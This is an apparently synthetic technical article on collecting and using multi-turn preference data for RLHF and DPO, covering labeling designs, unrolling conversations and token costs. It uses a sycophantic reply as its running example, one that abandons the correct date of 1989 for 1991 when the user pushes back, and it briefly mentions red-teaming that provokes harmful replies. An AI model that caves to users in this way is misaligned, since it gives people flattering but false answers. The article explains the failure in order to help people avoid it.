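# Multi-turn preference data: collecting labels, unrolling conversations, masking earlier turns and avoiding sycophancy

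## What multi-turn preference data is and how it trains a model

Multi-turn preference data is a record of which replies people preferred at one or more points in a conversation with an AI model. A person writes a message, the model produces two replies, and someone marks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices and use them to train the model to produce replies like the preferred ones more often. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI said it used to train ChatGPT.

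A *turn* is one user message and the model's reply to it. The *history* is everything in the conversation before the reply being judged, including the user's latest message. A *preference pair* is two replies to the same history, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, is the language model being trained. Given a history, it assigns a probability to every possible reply, and training shifts probability from some replies to others.

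### A conversation about the Berlin Wall

Suppose a conversation has four turns, and the model produces two candidate replies at each turn. Each user message is 50 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each reply is 250 tokens. At turn 1 the user asks when the Berlin Wall fell, and at turn 2 why it fell. At turn 3 the user writes, "I remember 1991. Are you sure?" One candidate reply keeps the correct answer, 1989, and the other apologizes and changes it to 1991. At turn 4 the user asks for a summary.

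The history grows from 50 tokens at turn 1 to 950 at turn 4, and 750 of those 950 are the model's own earlier replies. The content of those replies affects what the model writes next. If the history at turn 4 contains the apology, the model has to either summarize a wrong date or contradict what it just wrote.

### Why developers ask for choices

A programmer could write a rule that penalizes "1991" in this one conversation, but nobody knows how to write a rule that covers accuracy, tact and the right length for every question a user might ask. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, described the same difficulty with a robot that has to scramble an egg, where a simple formula for success tends to produce behavior that satisfies the formula but not the person. They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and asked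 which was better. People typically answered in three to five seconds. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which has no obvious formula.

The argument also applies to language. Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves.

A preference label records only which of two replies the labeler preferred, so if both candidates at turn 1 give a wrong year, one of them is still marked "chosen". The label also leaves out the reason for the choice. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, a single score combines helpfulness, honesty, tone and length with the effects of the labeler's culture and the interface. If labelers tend to prefer replies that agree with the user, the score reflects that too. This is one way a model acquires sycophancy, which means agreeing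 with or flattering users when it should correct them.

### From choices to a score

A *reward model* is a model that developers train on preference pairs to give any reply a score. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

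Here $x$ is the history, $y_c$ is the chosen reply, $y_r$ is the rejected reply, and the reward $r(x,y)$ is the score of reply $y$ after history $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers $y_c$ to $y_r$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose the reward model gives a score of 1.2 to the reply that sticks to 1989 and 0.2 to the reply that gives in. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that 73% of choices will go to the correct reply. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and a difference of 0 would give 50%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores wouldn't change the prediction. Christiano and colleagues compare this scoring to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

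Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the dataset as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a loss, which for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$. The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower.

The formula assumes that one stable score per reply lies behind everyone's choices. Lambert thinks real preferences break that assumption because they change over time, depend on framing and can be circular, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however far apart the two scores are. The version usually used for language models has no such cap.

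### From a score to a trained policy

Preference training normally starts from a model that can already answer questions through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which it learns to imitate example replies. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *next-token loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that comes next in the example.

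The fine-tuned model then serves as the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and RLHF looks for a new policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, first over histories $x$ from a dataset $D$ and then over replies $y$ that the policy itself produces, so the first term is the average reward. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference and is zero when the two are identical. The *KL weight* $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Without the penalty, training would lead the policy to odd replies that score well, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to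 what it was trained on.

How much $\beta$ matters is clear from the exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

$\pi^*$ is the best policy under the objective, and $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. A reward advantage of one point multiplies the odds of a reply by $e^{1/\beta}$. Say the reference policy is equally likely to produce either turn-3 reply, and the correct one scores a point higher. With $\beta = 1$ the correct reply's share of the two rises from 50% to 73%. With $\beta = 0.1$ it rises above 99.99%. A smaller $\beta$ means more optimization, and the arithmetic is just as strong in the other direction if the labelers preferred the apology. (Notation varies. Some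 papers put the inverse in front, so a reader comparing settings should check which way round the symbol goes.)

Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), rearranges the solution above to express the reward through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

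$Z(x)$ is hard to compute, since it sums over every possible reply. But it depends only on the history, and both replies in a preference pair share a history, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry takes the difference. What remains is a loss that needs only the preference pairs and the two policies:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

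$\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $D$ is now the set of preference pairs with their histories. Each fraction is a reply's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the reference. At the start the two policies are the same, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$. Suppose that after some training, with $\beta = 0.1$, the chosen reply is $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as likely as before and the rejected reply is $e^{-3}$ (about 1/20) times as likely. The expression inside $\sigma$ is then $0.1 \times (2 + 3) = 0.5$, and the loss has fallen to about 0.47.

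Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen reply up and that of the rejected reply down, and pushes harder on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. But the loss rewards only the gap between the two replies. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both often become less likely, with the rejected one falling further. He also reports that full reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better than DPO in controlled comparisons, though DPO is still widely used because it is simple and because the data usually matter more than the algorithm.

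The logarithm of a reply's probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so each 250-token reply in the Berlin Wall conversation contributes 250 terms. The training code has to identify those 250 tokens.

### Why conversations are harder than single questions

Every formula above has one history and one reply. In standard RLHF, the model replies once to a prompt, the reply is scored, and the exchange ends. In a conversation, the reply also influences what the user writes next and becomes part of the next history. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual workaround, which is to treat the history as one long prompt and train only on the last reply. The formulas then work unchanged.

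The workaround has two drawbacks. First, a label on one reply doesn't directly measure how that reply affects the conversation three turns later, which is why Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, compare two whole conversations instead. Second, the data may not be *on-policy*, meaning generated by the model in training or a close predecessor. If some other model wrote the earlier replies in the dataset, the policy trains on histories unlike those it will have in use, where the earlier replies are its own.

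Models perform worse when a task's instructions are spread over a conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split task instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, average performance fell from 90% with the full instruction to 65% with the pieces. (The abstract gives the drop as 39%, which does not match those two averages.) The models tended to guess an answer early and then rely on it.

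Those results came from models of early 2025, but the problem persists. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found relative performance drops of up to roughly 30% when users changed what they wanted partway through. Not every model is affected. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before answering and found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. Researchers also disagree on the cause. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability, and they recover much of the loss by rewriting the user's messages into explicit instructions.

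The model's own earlier replies cause at least part of the trouble. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations, including some with GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model rewrite its last reply. Scores rose by a small amount, 0.027 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also picked 237 conversations that had gone badly and blanked out one reply at a time. Most of these edits changed nothing, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved the outcome. A few bad replies seem to cause most of the damage, which is a reason to care about what happens at a moment like turn 3.

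Multi-turn training data can narrow the gap. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to compare a model's reply at the end of a conversation with the same model's reply to the same request on its own. A score below 50% means that the conversation made the reply worse. GPT-5.2 scored 47.6%. The open model Olmo 3 7B scored 35.0% after DPO on single-turn pairs alone, and 44.2% when the researchers added 20,000 synthetic conversations to the training data. Each synthetic pair contained one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and no human chose between them. The result therefore supports training on multi-turn pairs, but doesn't show how much human labels add.

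Doing this with human choices takes three steps. *Labeling* means having someone choose between candidate replies at one or more turns of a conversation. *Unrolling* means making a separate training example from each labeled turn, with its own history and preference pair. *Masking* means specifying which tokens count in the loss, so that the model still gets earlier turns as context but isn't trained to produce them.

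## Collecting a preference on each turn

A team that collects multi-turn preferences first has to decide whether its labelers will compare two versions of the last reply only, two replies at every turn, or two whole conversations.

The Berlin Wall conversation gives a rough idea of how much work each label takes. An annotator who labels only turn 4 reads 950 tokens of history and two 250-token replies, or 1,450 tokens for one label. An annotator who holds the conversation and chooses a reply at each turn writes four short messages and reads eight replies, which is 2,000 tokens of reading for four labels, or 500 per label. Comparing two whole four-turn conversations means reading 2,400 tokens for one label.

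### The last reply, every reply or the whole conversation

Labeling the last reply is the easiest method to organize, because the conversation already exists. A team can generate both candidate replies in advance and send them to as many labelers as it likes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at NVIDIA did this for 40,476 examples. The team took real conversations from two public collections and had two different models, from a pool of 17, answer the last user message. The average example has 3.5 turns of context.

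The researchers wanted no text from ChatGPT in the dataset, so they also had models from the pool rewrite the earlier replies, and showed the labelers only the new versions. But the users wrote their later messages in answer to the old replies, so those messages may not fit the new ones. For example, a user may have asked "Are you sure?" after a reply that gave 1989, while the labeler sees that question after a reply that gives 1991.

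Labeling every reply takes less reading per label. It also covers turn 3, where the user disputes the date, while a label on the final summary would miss that turn. Choices at later turns don't seem much harder to learn from. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that their reward model predicted people's choices slightly better on the first turn than on later turns, and about equally well across the later turns. Still, four labels from one conversation provide less information than four labels from four conversations, since they share a topic and usually a labeler.

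A label on a whole conversation can reflect faults that emerge only over several turns, such as repetition or contradiction. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared the methods on pairs of chatbots, in conversations with six messages per side, and found that none was always the best at detecting that one chatbot was better than the other. Choosing at each turn worked well when the two chatbots clearly differed in how well their replies fit the conversation, for instance because they were trained on different datasets. Comparing whole conversations worked better when the difference was subtle or was a general pattern, such as the average length of replies. Smith and colleagues were evaluating finished chatbots rather than collecting training data, but a reward model can't learn to score a difference that its labels don't reflect.

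Whole-conversation labels may give little weight to mistakes in the middle. Smith and colleagues cite psychological research in which people forming an overall judgment of a sequence give extra weight to its beginning and end. A team that labels each turn can still capture some of what annotators prefer over a longer conversation by asking about it in the question. Smith and colleagues asked, "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?"

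Whole conversations are also slow to judge. In *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback* (2024), raters took 13 minutes on average to compare two pairs of conversations, and were paid £2.75. They also answered detailed questions about each pair, so a single overall choice would be faster. But the conversations were long enough that the researchers added a comprehension question for each one to check that raters had read it.

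*Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes the best-known source of conversation-level choices, a public website where users talk to two models at once and vote for the better one. By January 2024 the site had received around 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users. Each model continues from its own earlier replies, so their histories differ after the first turn. This is a problem for developers who use the two final replies as a preference pair for DPO, which needs both replies to share a history. According to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026), the chat dataset LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations without preference labels, while Arena Human Preference 140K includes them.

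*INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds of label. People rated individual turns and then whole conversations, in chats that mixed text and images. Models trained on the turn-level labels captured human preferences better than those trained on the conversation-level labels. AI judges agreed with people about 60% of the time on single turns and markedly less often on whole conversations, so conversation-level labels are also harder to automate. Labeling every turn looks like the better default for most teams, perhaps with a small set of whole-conversation comparisons to catch repetition and drift.

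### Which reply the conversation continues from

When a labeler chooses between two replies at every turn, one of them has to become part of the conversation. Lambert writes that the usual rule is to continue from the chosen reply. *The RLLChatbot* (2018) describes an early chatbot competition entry that followed this rule. Users picked one of several candidate replies and wrote their next message in answer to it, and the software saved the other candidates too. After at least five exchanges, users could stop and score the whole conversation from 1 to 5, ignoring the replies they hadn't picked.

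Continuing from the chosen reply keeps the conversation natural, because people respond to something they wanted to read. It also means the team has to keep a model running while the labeler types. Someone, usually the person who wrote the message, has to choose a reply before the conversation can go on. Since somebody preferred every earlier reply in the history, the dataset contains fewer conversations that have gone wrong than it would if the replies were picked at random.

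Another option is to choose at random which reply continues the conversation. With two candidates per turn, the history at turn 4 would contain three randomly chosen replies, and 7 in 8 such histories would include at least one that the labeler rejected. In the Berlin Wall conversation, the model would sometimes have to write its summary after having apologized for the correct date. That is useful practice for the model, but labelers would spend much of their time answering replies they had just rejected.

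Meta came close to this when it collected test conversations for Llama 2. *Llama 2* (2023) lists four ways in which people held these conversations: with ChatGPT, with Llama 2-Chat, with whichever of the two gave the better reply at each turn, and with the two models alternating regardless of quality. Meta collected the conversations to compare models fairly and used them as test prompts, so they don't show how such a mixture would work as training data. A compromise is to pick a reply at random, with higher-scoring replies more likely to be picked. *The RLLChatbot* describes this option for choosing which reply the chatbot sends.

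Keeping several branches avoids the choice and turns one opening message into a tree of conversations. But following both replies at every turn quickly adds work. The Berlin Wall example would have one history at turn 1, two at turn 2, four at turn 3 and eight at turn 4. That makes 15 comparisons and 30 replies, while a single line of conversation needs 4 comparisons and 8 replies.

OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, kept its conversation trees small. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports a target of nine messages per tree, with at most two replies to any message and a maximum depth of five. The website gave volunteers one small task at a time, such as writing an opening message, replying as the assistant, replying as the user, or ranking several replies to the same message. If someone left after a single task, others could continue the conversation.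 Since volunteers also wrote the assistant's replies, the project didn't need a live model.

More than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Of the 66,497 conversation trees, 52,159 contained only an opening message still waiting for a reply. The 10,968 complete trees have about 8.4 messages each. The project's settings required three rankings for each reply, and volunteers often disagreed, so Kilcher and colleagues merged the rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. It counts how many people preferred each reply to each other reply, then fixes the order one pair at a time, starting with the clearest majority and skipping any result that would contradict the order already fixed.

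For preference training, the main drawback of this dataset is that it isn't on-policy for any model, because people wrote nearly all of the replies. The user's side is also less realistic than it looks, since the person who writes a follow-up question may not be the one who asked the first question. Chen and colleagues built their trees with models instead of volunteers. At each step the models proposed ten follow-up questions, and the researchers' software kept one to three. The models then wrote more than ten answers to each remaining question, and the software kept two to four. People then judged the turns and pruned the branches. This is much faster than relying on volunteers to write the conversations, but no real user wrote the follow-ups.

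### Anthropic's procedure in 2022

The work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic is still one of the most detailed public accounts of labeling at every turn, but it is old and may not reflect how the company works today. The survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found no further information in Anthropic's later publications on how it selects prompts or how much preference data it collects.

In a chat window, a worker asked the model for help with any text-only task and received two replies. The worker chose the more helpful and honest one on a scale that also recorded the strength of the preference. The chosen reply became the model's turn in the conversation. The worker then wrote a follow-up message and compared two new replies. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The two replies could come from the same model or from different ones. When the models differed, Anthropic also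 learned from the choices which was better.

In *red-teaming* tasks, workers instead tried to provoke harmful replies, chose the more harmful of the two and continued from that one. The helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while the red-teaming conversations tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues believed that this difference made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised other teams working on harmlessness to have people mostly choose the better reply.

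The data came in three tranches, from successively better models:

| Tranche | Models in the chat window | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An initial model with no preference training | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with a reward model picking the best of (usually) 16 replies | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF-trained models, refreshed roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | none |

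The first tranche of choices trained the reward model that selected replies for the second, and the weekly models of the third trained on the choices collected so far. The weekly updates were meant to keep the data close to on-policy. As the models improve, their replies become unlike the ones the reward model was trained to score, and new comparisons correct for that. Anthropic's reward models rated the replies in the online tranche higher, and workers preferred the models trained on it. But some of the gain may have come from the workers, who probably got better at the task over the same period.

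Anthropic selected its workers by their writing. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also be good judges of replies, and writing was quicker to check than judgment. They began with US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and noticed that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. After reading samples of their conversations, the researchers kept the best workers and added freelancers from Upwork. The core group came to about 30 people, whose tastes shaped most of the dataset.

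The researchers didn't filter workers by the quality of their choices. When they later compared their own judgments with the workers' on about 320 examples, the two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They had also tried having workers review one another's conversations, but workers who discussed difficult topics got lower agreement scores because the two replies were harder to tell apart. Dropping workers for low agreement would have removed some of the most ambitious conversations.

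The instructions mostly left "helpful" to the workers' intuition but were firm about honesty. They warned that the model would make up facts, websites and statistics, and told workers never to reward it for a false statement. Even so, workers often preferred replies with broken web links, which they could have checked with one click. The instructions rarely dealt directly with users who are wrong, but a later message to the core group suggested testing the model with nonsense, such as asking why machine screws are important when cooking pasta. The message explained that the model should learn to contradict the user in such cases.

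During the online phase, the Upwork workers could also edit one of the replies. When they did, Anthropic stored the edited version as chosen and the original as rejected, in place of the comparison between the two model replies. This affected less than 10% of the online data.

### Strength of preference, ties and edits

Most teams record how strongly a labeler prefers a reply, and use that rating mainly to decide which comparisons to discard. The Bradley–Terry loss requires a winner, so it has no natural place for ties. Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no middle option, and told workers to pick a button near the middle if the two replies were equally good or bad. The researchers then dropped every comparison with the weakest level of preference and weighted the rest equally.

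Meta's labelers for Llama 2 wrote a message, chose between replies from two different versions of the model, and rated how much better their choice was. *Llama 2* reports that, on held-out helpfulness data, the helpfulness reward model predicted the labeler's choice 80.7% of the time when the labeler rated it "significantly better", 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better", and 54.7% for "negligibly better" or "unsure". The last figure is barely better than guessing, so there is little to learn from those pairs.

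Such pairs also become more common as a project goes on. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last, with an average of 3.9 turns per conversation. The share of near-ties rose sharply over that time because the newer models often gave two good replies that people had trouble choosing between. A budget that assumes a constant yield of useful labels will therefore be too small.

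Meta also tried using the strength of preference inside the loss. It subtracted a margin $m$ from the difference between the two scores:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m\big)$$

The margin was 1 for "significantly better" and fell in steps to 0 for the weakest level, so the reward model had to put a wider gap between the two responses' scores when one was clearly better. Its average accuracy rose from 62.5% to 63.0%. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as the dataset grew.

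*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar process with stricter filtering. People compared two replies at every turn and again rated the strength of their preference on four levels, but only pairs at the two strongest levels were used for training. Conversations averaged 3.8 turns overall, but the average was 4.1 for general English, 3.2 for coding and 1.6 for reasoning and tool use. This breakdown is useful to anyone buying or building a "multi-turn" dataset, since the long conversations may all be about one kind of task.

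For Llama 3, Meta also let labelers improve the reply they chose, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model how to improve it. Some examples therefore contain three ranked replies, with the edited one first, then the chosen one, then the rejected one. Editing helps most when both original replies are bad, because otherwise the example would contain no good reply. Meta collected preferences over six rounds. It trained reward models on the preference data from all rounds so far, but used mainly the most recent batches for DPO because they were closer to on-policy.

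At NVIDIA, three to five people independently judged each pair. They chose a whole number from −3 (the first reply is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and wrote a sentence or two to justify it. If they marked both replies as invalid, the team removed the example. The team kept the three scores closest to one another and rounded their average, but discarded the example if those three were more than 2 points apart. Scores of −1, +1 and +1 average 0.33, which rounds to 0, so a tie can result even though no labeler could choose one. Wang and colleagues published the ties but left them out of reward-model training.

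After this filtering, agreement between labelers was 0.89 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is hard to compare with Anthropic's 63% because NVIDIA's measure gives partial credit for near misses and the team calculated it after removing outlying scores and disputed examples. NVIDIA's labelers probably did agree more, since they needed relevant qualifications, such as a degree for science questions or work experience for programming ones. They could search the web to check facts but weren't allowed to use language models.

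The choice of vendor can affect the labels too. NVIDIA bought its general, science and programming labels from Scale AI and its multilingual ones from a company called Translated. Scale AI's labelers mostly gave firm judgments, while Translated's hedged more. Wang and colleagues suspect the labelers were trained differently, but the multilingual questions may also have been easier, so that the replies differed less in quality. If a team filters by strength of preference, a difference like this changes how much data it keeps in each language.

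Collecting this data is expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, as a small one. He advises buyers to expect more quality problems in the early batches and to have their training code ready before the first delivery, because the data becomes less useful as the model changes.

### Adding synthetic turns to single-turn data

Single-turn preference pairs are much easier to find than multi-turn ones. TurnWise, a method Graf and colleagues published in March 2026, builds conversations from single-turn data by generating the earlier turns.

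The method starts with a real user's prompt. GPT-4.1 writes other messages that the same user might have sent. Some are paraphrases, which imitate a user who didn't like the first answer and asks again, and others are related questions, which imitate a user exploring a topic. A model answers these messages, and the software puts the turns before the original prompt until the conversation has between two and eight user messages. The original prompt stays at the end so that any existing preference pair for it remains usable. For example, a pair of replies to "Why did the Berlin Wall fall?" could get earlier turns about who built the wall and when.

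Graf and colleagues made new pairs for their experiments. The chosen reply came from GPT-4.1 and the rejected one from GPT-3.5 Turbo, or they came from a large and a small version of the open model Qwen 3. Some of the training sets included *self-talk*, in which a model plays the user and reacts to the replies it gets.

The table shows the results for Olmo 3 7B. The first column of scores is the comparison with the model's own single-turn answers. The next two give the model's win rate against GPT-4's single-turn answers, first when the model replies at the end of a conversation and then when it gets only the request. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU tests knowledge.

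| Training data | Against own single-turn answer | Against GPT-4, in conversation | Against GPT-4, single turn | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, original | 30.1 | 10.0 | 23.9 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| + 10,000 TurnWise | 42.9 | 24.1 | 25.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| + 10,000 TurnWise and self-talk | 41.9 | 20.7 | 25.6 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| + 20,000 TurnWise and self-talk | 42.7 | 22.2 | 24.8 | 75.6 | 62.7 |
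| DPO, single-turn pairs only | 35.0 | 37.4 | 42.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| + 10,000 TurnWise | 41.2 | 39.1 | 43.8 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| + 10,000 TurnWise and self-talk | 40.9 | 38.7 | 44.9 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
| + 20,000 TurnWise and self-talk | 44.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

DPO improved conversation while barely changing scores on the two single-turn tests. Supervised fine-tuning on multi-turn data improved conversation more but lowered scores by 4.6 to 8.5 points on IFEval and 3.5 to 5.3 points on MMLU. Graf and colleagues suspect that supervised fine-tuning is more sensitive to reply quality because the model imitates the replies directly, while preference training depends more on the difference between two replies. They recommend adding multi-turn data at the preference stage or using a strong model to write it.

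Part of the improvement does not depend on having multiple turns. Graf and colleagues repeated the experiment with the mixed set of 10,000 but cut every conversation down to a single user message. Under DPO, the score against the model's own answers still rose from 35.0 to 38.9, compared with 40.9 for the full conversations. So about two thirds of that gain came from adding more chat data of any kind, and under supervised fine-tuning the share was more than four fifths. The win rates against GPT-4 give more support to using full conversations. With the shortened data, the DPO model's win rate rose to 50.1 on single turns but only to 38.6 in conversation, a wider gap than the full conversations left. All these figures come from single runs, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

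The stacked conversations also can't contain a true *pushback turn*, in which the user disputes what the model has just said, and this matters for avoiding sycophancy. GPT-4.1 writes the user messages without seeing any reply, but a message like "I remember 1991. Are you sure?" makes sense only as a response to a particular answer. Self-talk could produce such turns, but Graf and colleagues asked for three other kinds of user behavior: changing the instructions, seeking clarification and building on new information. A team that wants pushback in its data has to ask for it explicitly or collect it from people.

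### What to store with each label

A labeled turn is easy to store badly. If a team keeps only the history and the two replies, it can train on them, but it can't find out later who made the choice or which model wrote the text. The *prompt author* is the person who wrote the user messages. An *independent labeler* is someone who judges the replies without having written those messages. A dataset needs a separate field for each role, even when one person fills both. A record for turn 3 of the Berlin Wall conversation might look like this:

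| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | No. 412 | Keeps all turns of a conversation on the same side of a training/test split |
| Turn | 3 | Shows whether choices change as conversations get longer |
| Prompt author | Person 17 | Allows a comparison between authors' choices and other people's |
| Labeler | Person 17 | Reveals whether a few people dominate the data |
| Model version | Week 6 model for both replies | Shows how close the data are to on-policy |
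| Both replies | Full text of the reply that keeps 1989 and the one that changes it to 1991 | Supplies the preference pair |
| Strength of preference | Slightly better, for the reply that keeps 1989 | Allows filtering of near-ties at any later point |
| Reply continued | The one that keeps 1989 | Records whether the conversation followed the labeler's choice |

A few more fields take almost no effort to record. The order of the two replies on the screen lets a team check whether labelers favor the first one they read. The version of the instructions matters because "chosen" meant the more harmful reply in Anthropic's red-teaming tasks. When several people judge the same pair, their individual scores are worth keeping alongside the average, since scores of −1, +1 and +1 have a rounded average of 0, which hides the disagreement. If a team rewrites earlier replies, as NVIDIA did, it should store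 the history exactly as the labeler saw it.

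## Turning a labelled conversation into training examples

DPO takes one history and two replies at a time, so unrolling a conversation with labels on four turns produces four training examples, or *rows*. Lambert describes this as common practice. If people labeled only the last reply, the conversation is already a single row.

### The procedure

1. Start with an empty history.
2. Add the next user message to the history.
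3. If the turn has a label, store a row with a copy of the history, the chosen reply and the rejected reply.
4. Add the reply that the conversation continued from to the history.
5. Go back to step 2 until the conversation ends.

Most mistakes happen in steps 3 and 4. If the code adds the reply to the history before storing the row, the history contains the answer, and the model can learn to repeat it. Step 3 copies the history to avoid a similar problem. In Python, rows that point to the same list all change when the list grows, so without the copy, row 1 ends up with the entire conversation as its history.

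The reply in step 4 is usually the chosen one. If a team randomly picked which reply to continue from, the code has to look up which one the user answered.

Here are the rows for the Berlin Wall conversation. U1 to U4 are the user messages, C1 to C4 are the chosen replies, and R1 to R4 are the rejected ones. At turn 3, the labeler preferred the reply that keeps 1989 as the year. The conversation always continued from the chosen reply.

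| Row | History | Chosen | Rejected | Tokens in history | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U1 | C1 | R1 | 50 | 600 |
| 2 | U1 C1 U2 | C2 | R2 | 350 | 1,200 |
| 3 | U1 C1 U2 C2 U3 | C3 (keeps 1989) | R3 (changes to 1991) | 650 | 1,800 |
| 4 | U1 C1 U2 C2 U3 C3 U4 | C4 | R4 | 950 | 2,400 |

The history of row 4 contains the reply the labeler chose at turn 3. If the labeler had chosen the apology, row 3 would train the model to give in, and both summaries in row 4 would follow an apology for a correct date. A reviewer who later spotted the mistake could swap the two replies in row 3 but should leave the history of row 4 unchanged, because the user wrote the last message after reading the apology and the model wrote both summaries with the apology in its context.

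Teams also have to decide how to store the conversation history. In *DPO training data format*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, a developer asks whether the chosen and rejected columns should each repeat the whole conversation, having found notebooks that do it both ways. The developer settles on separate fields for the prompt, chosen reply and rejected reply, which is safer because a history stored once can't differ between the two replies. If a dataset does store the conversation twice, the code should split it at the start of the last reply, not where the two texts first differ, because both replies may begin with the same words, such as "The Berlin Wall fell in".

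### What the repetition costs

The usual training code builds two sequences from each row, the history plus the chosen reply and the history plus the rejected reply, and runs the model on both. That makes 2 × (50 + 250) = 600 tokens for row 1 and 6,000 for all four rows. The conversation has only 2,200 distinct tokens, 200 in the user messages and 2,000 in the eight replies. The replies being compared account for 2,000 of the 6,000 tokens, and the other 4,000 are history, which includes the first user message eight times.

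Longer conversations are worse. With $N$ turns, $u$ tokens per user message and $a$ tokens per reply, the rows contain

$$2\sum_{t=1}^{N} t\,(u+a) = N(N+1)(u+a)$$

tokens, while the number of distinct tokens is only $N(u+2a)$. Eight turns of the same size would produce 21,600 tokens from 4,400 distinct ones. DPO also needs each reply's probability under the reference policy, which means another pass over the same rows, though a team can do this once and save the results because the reference policy never changes.

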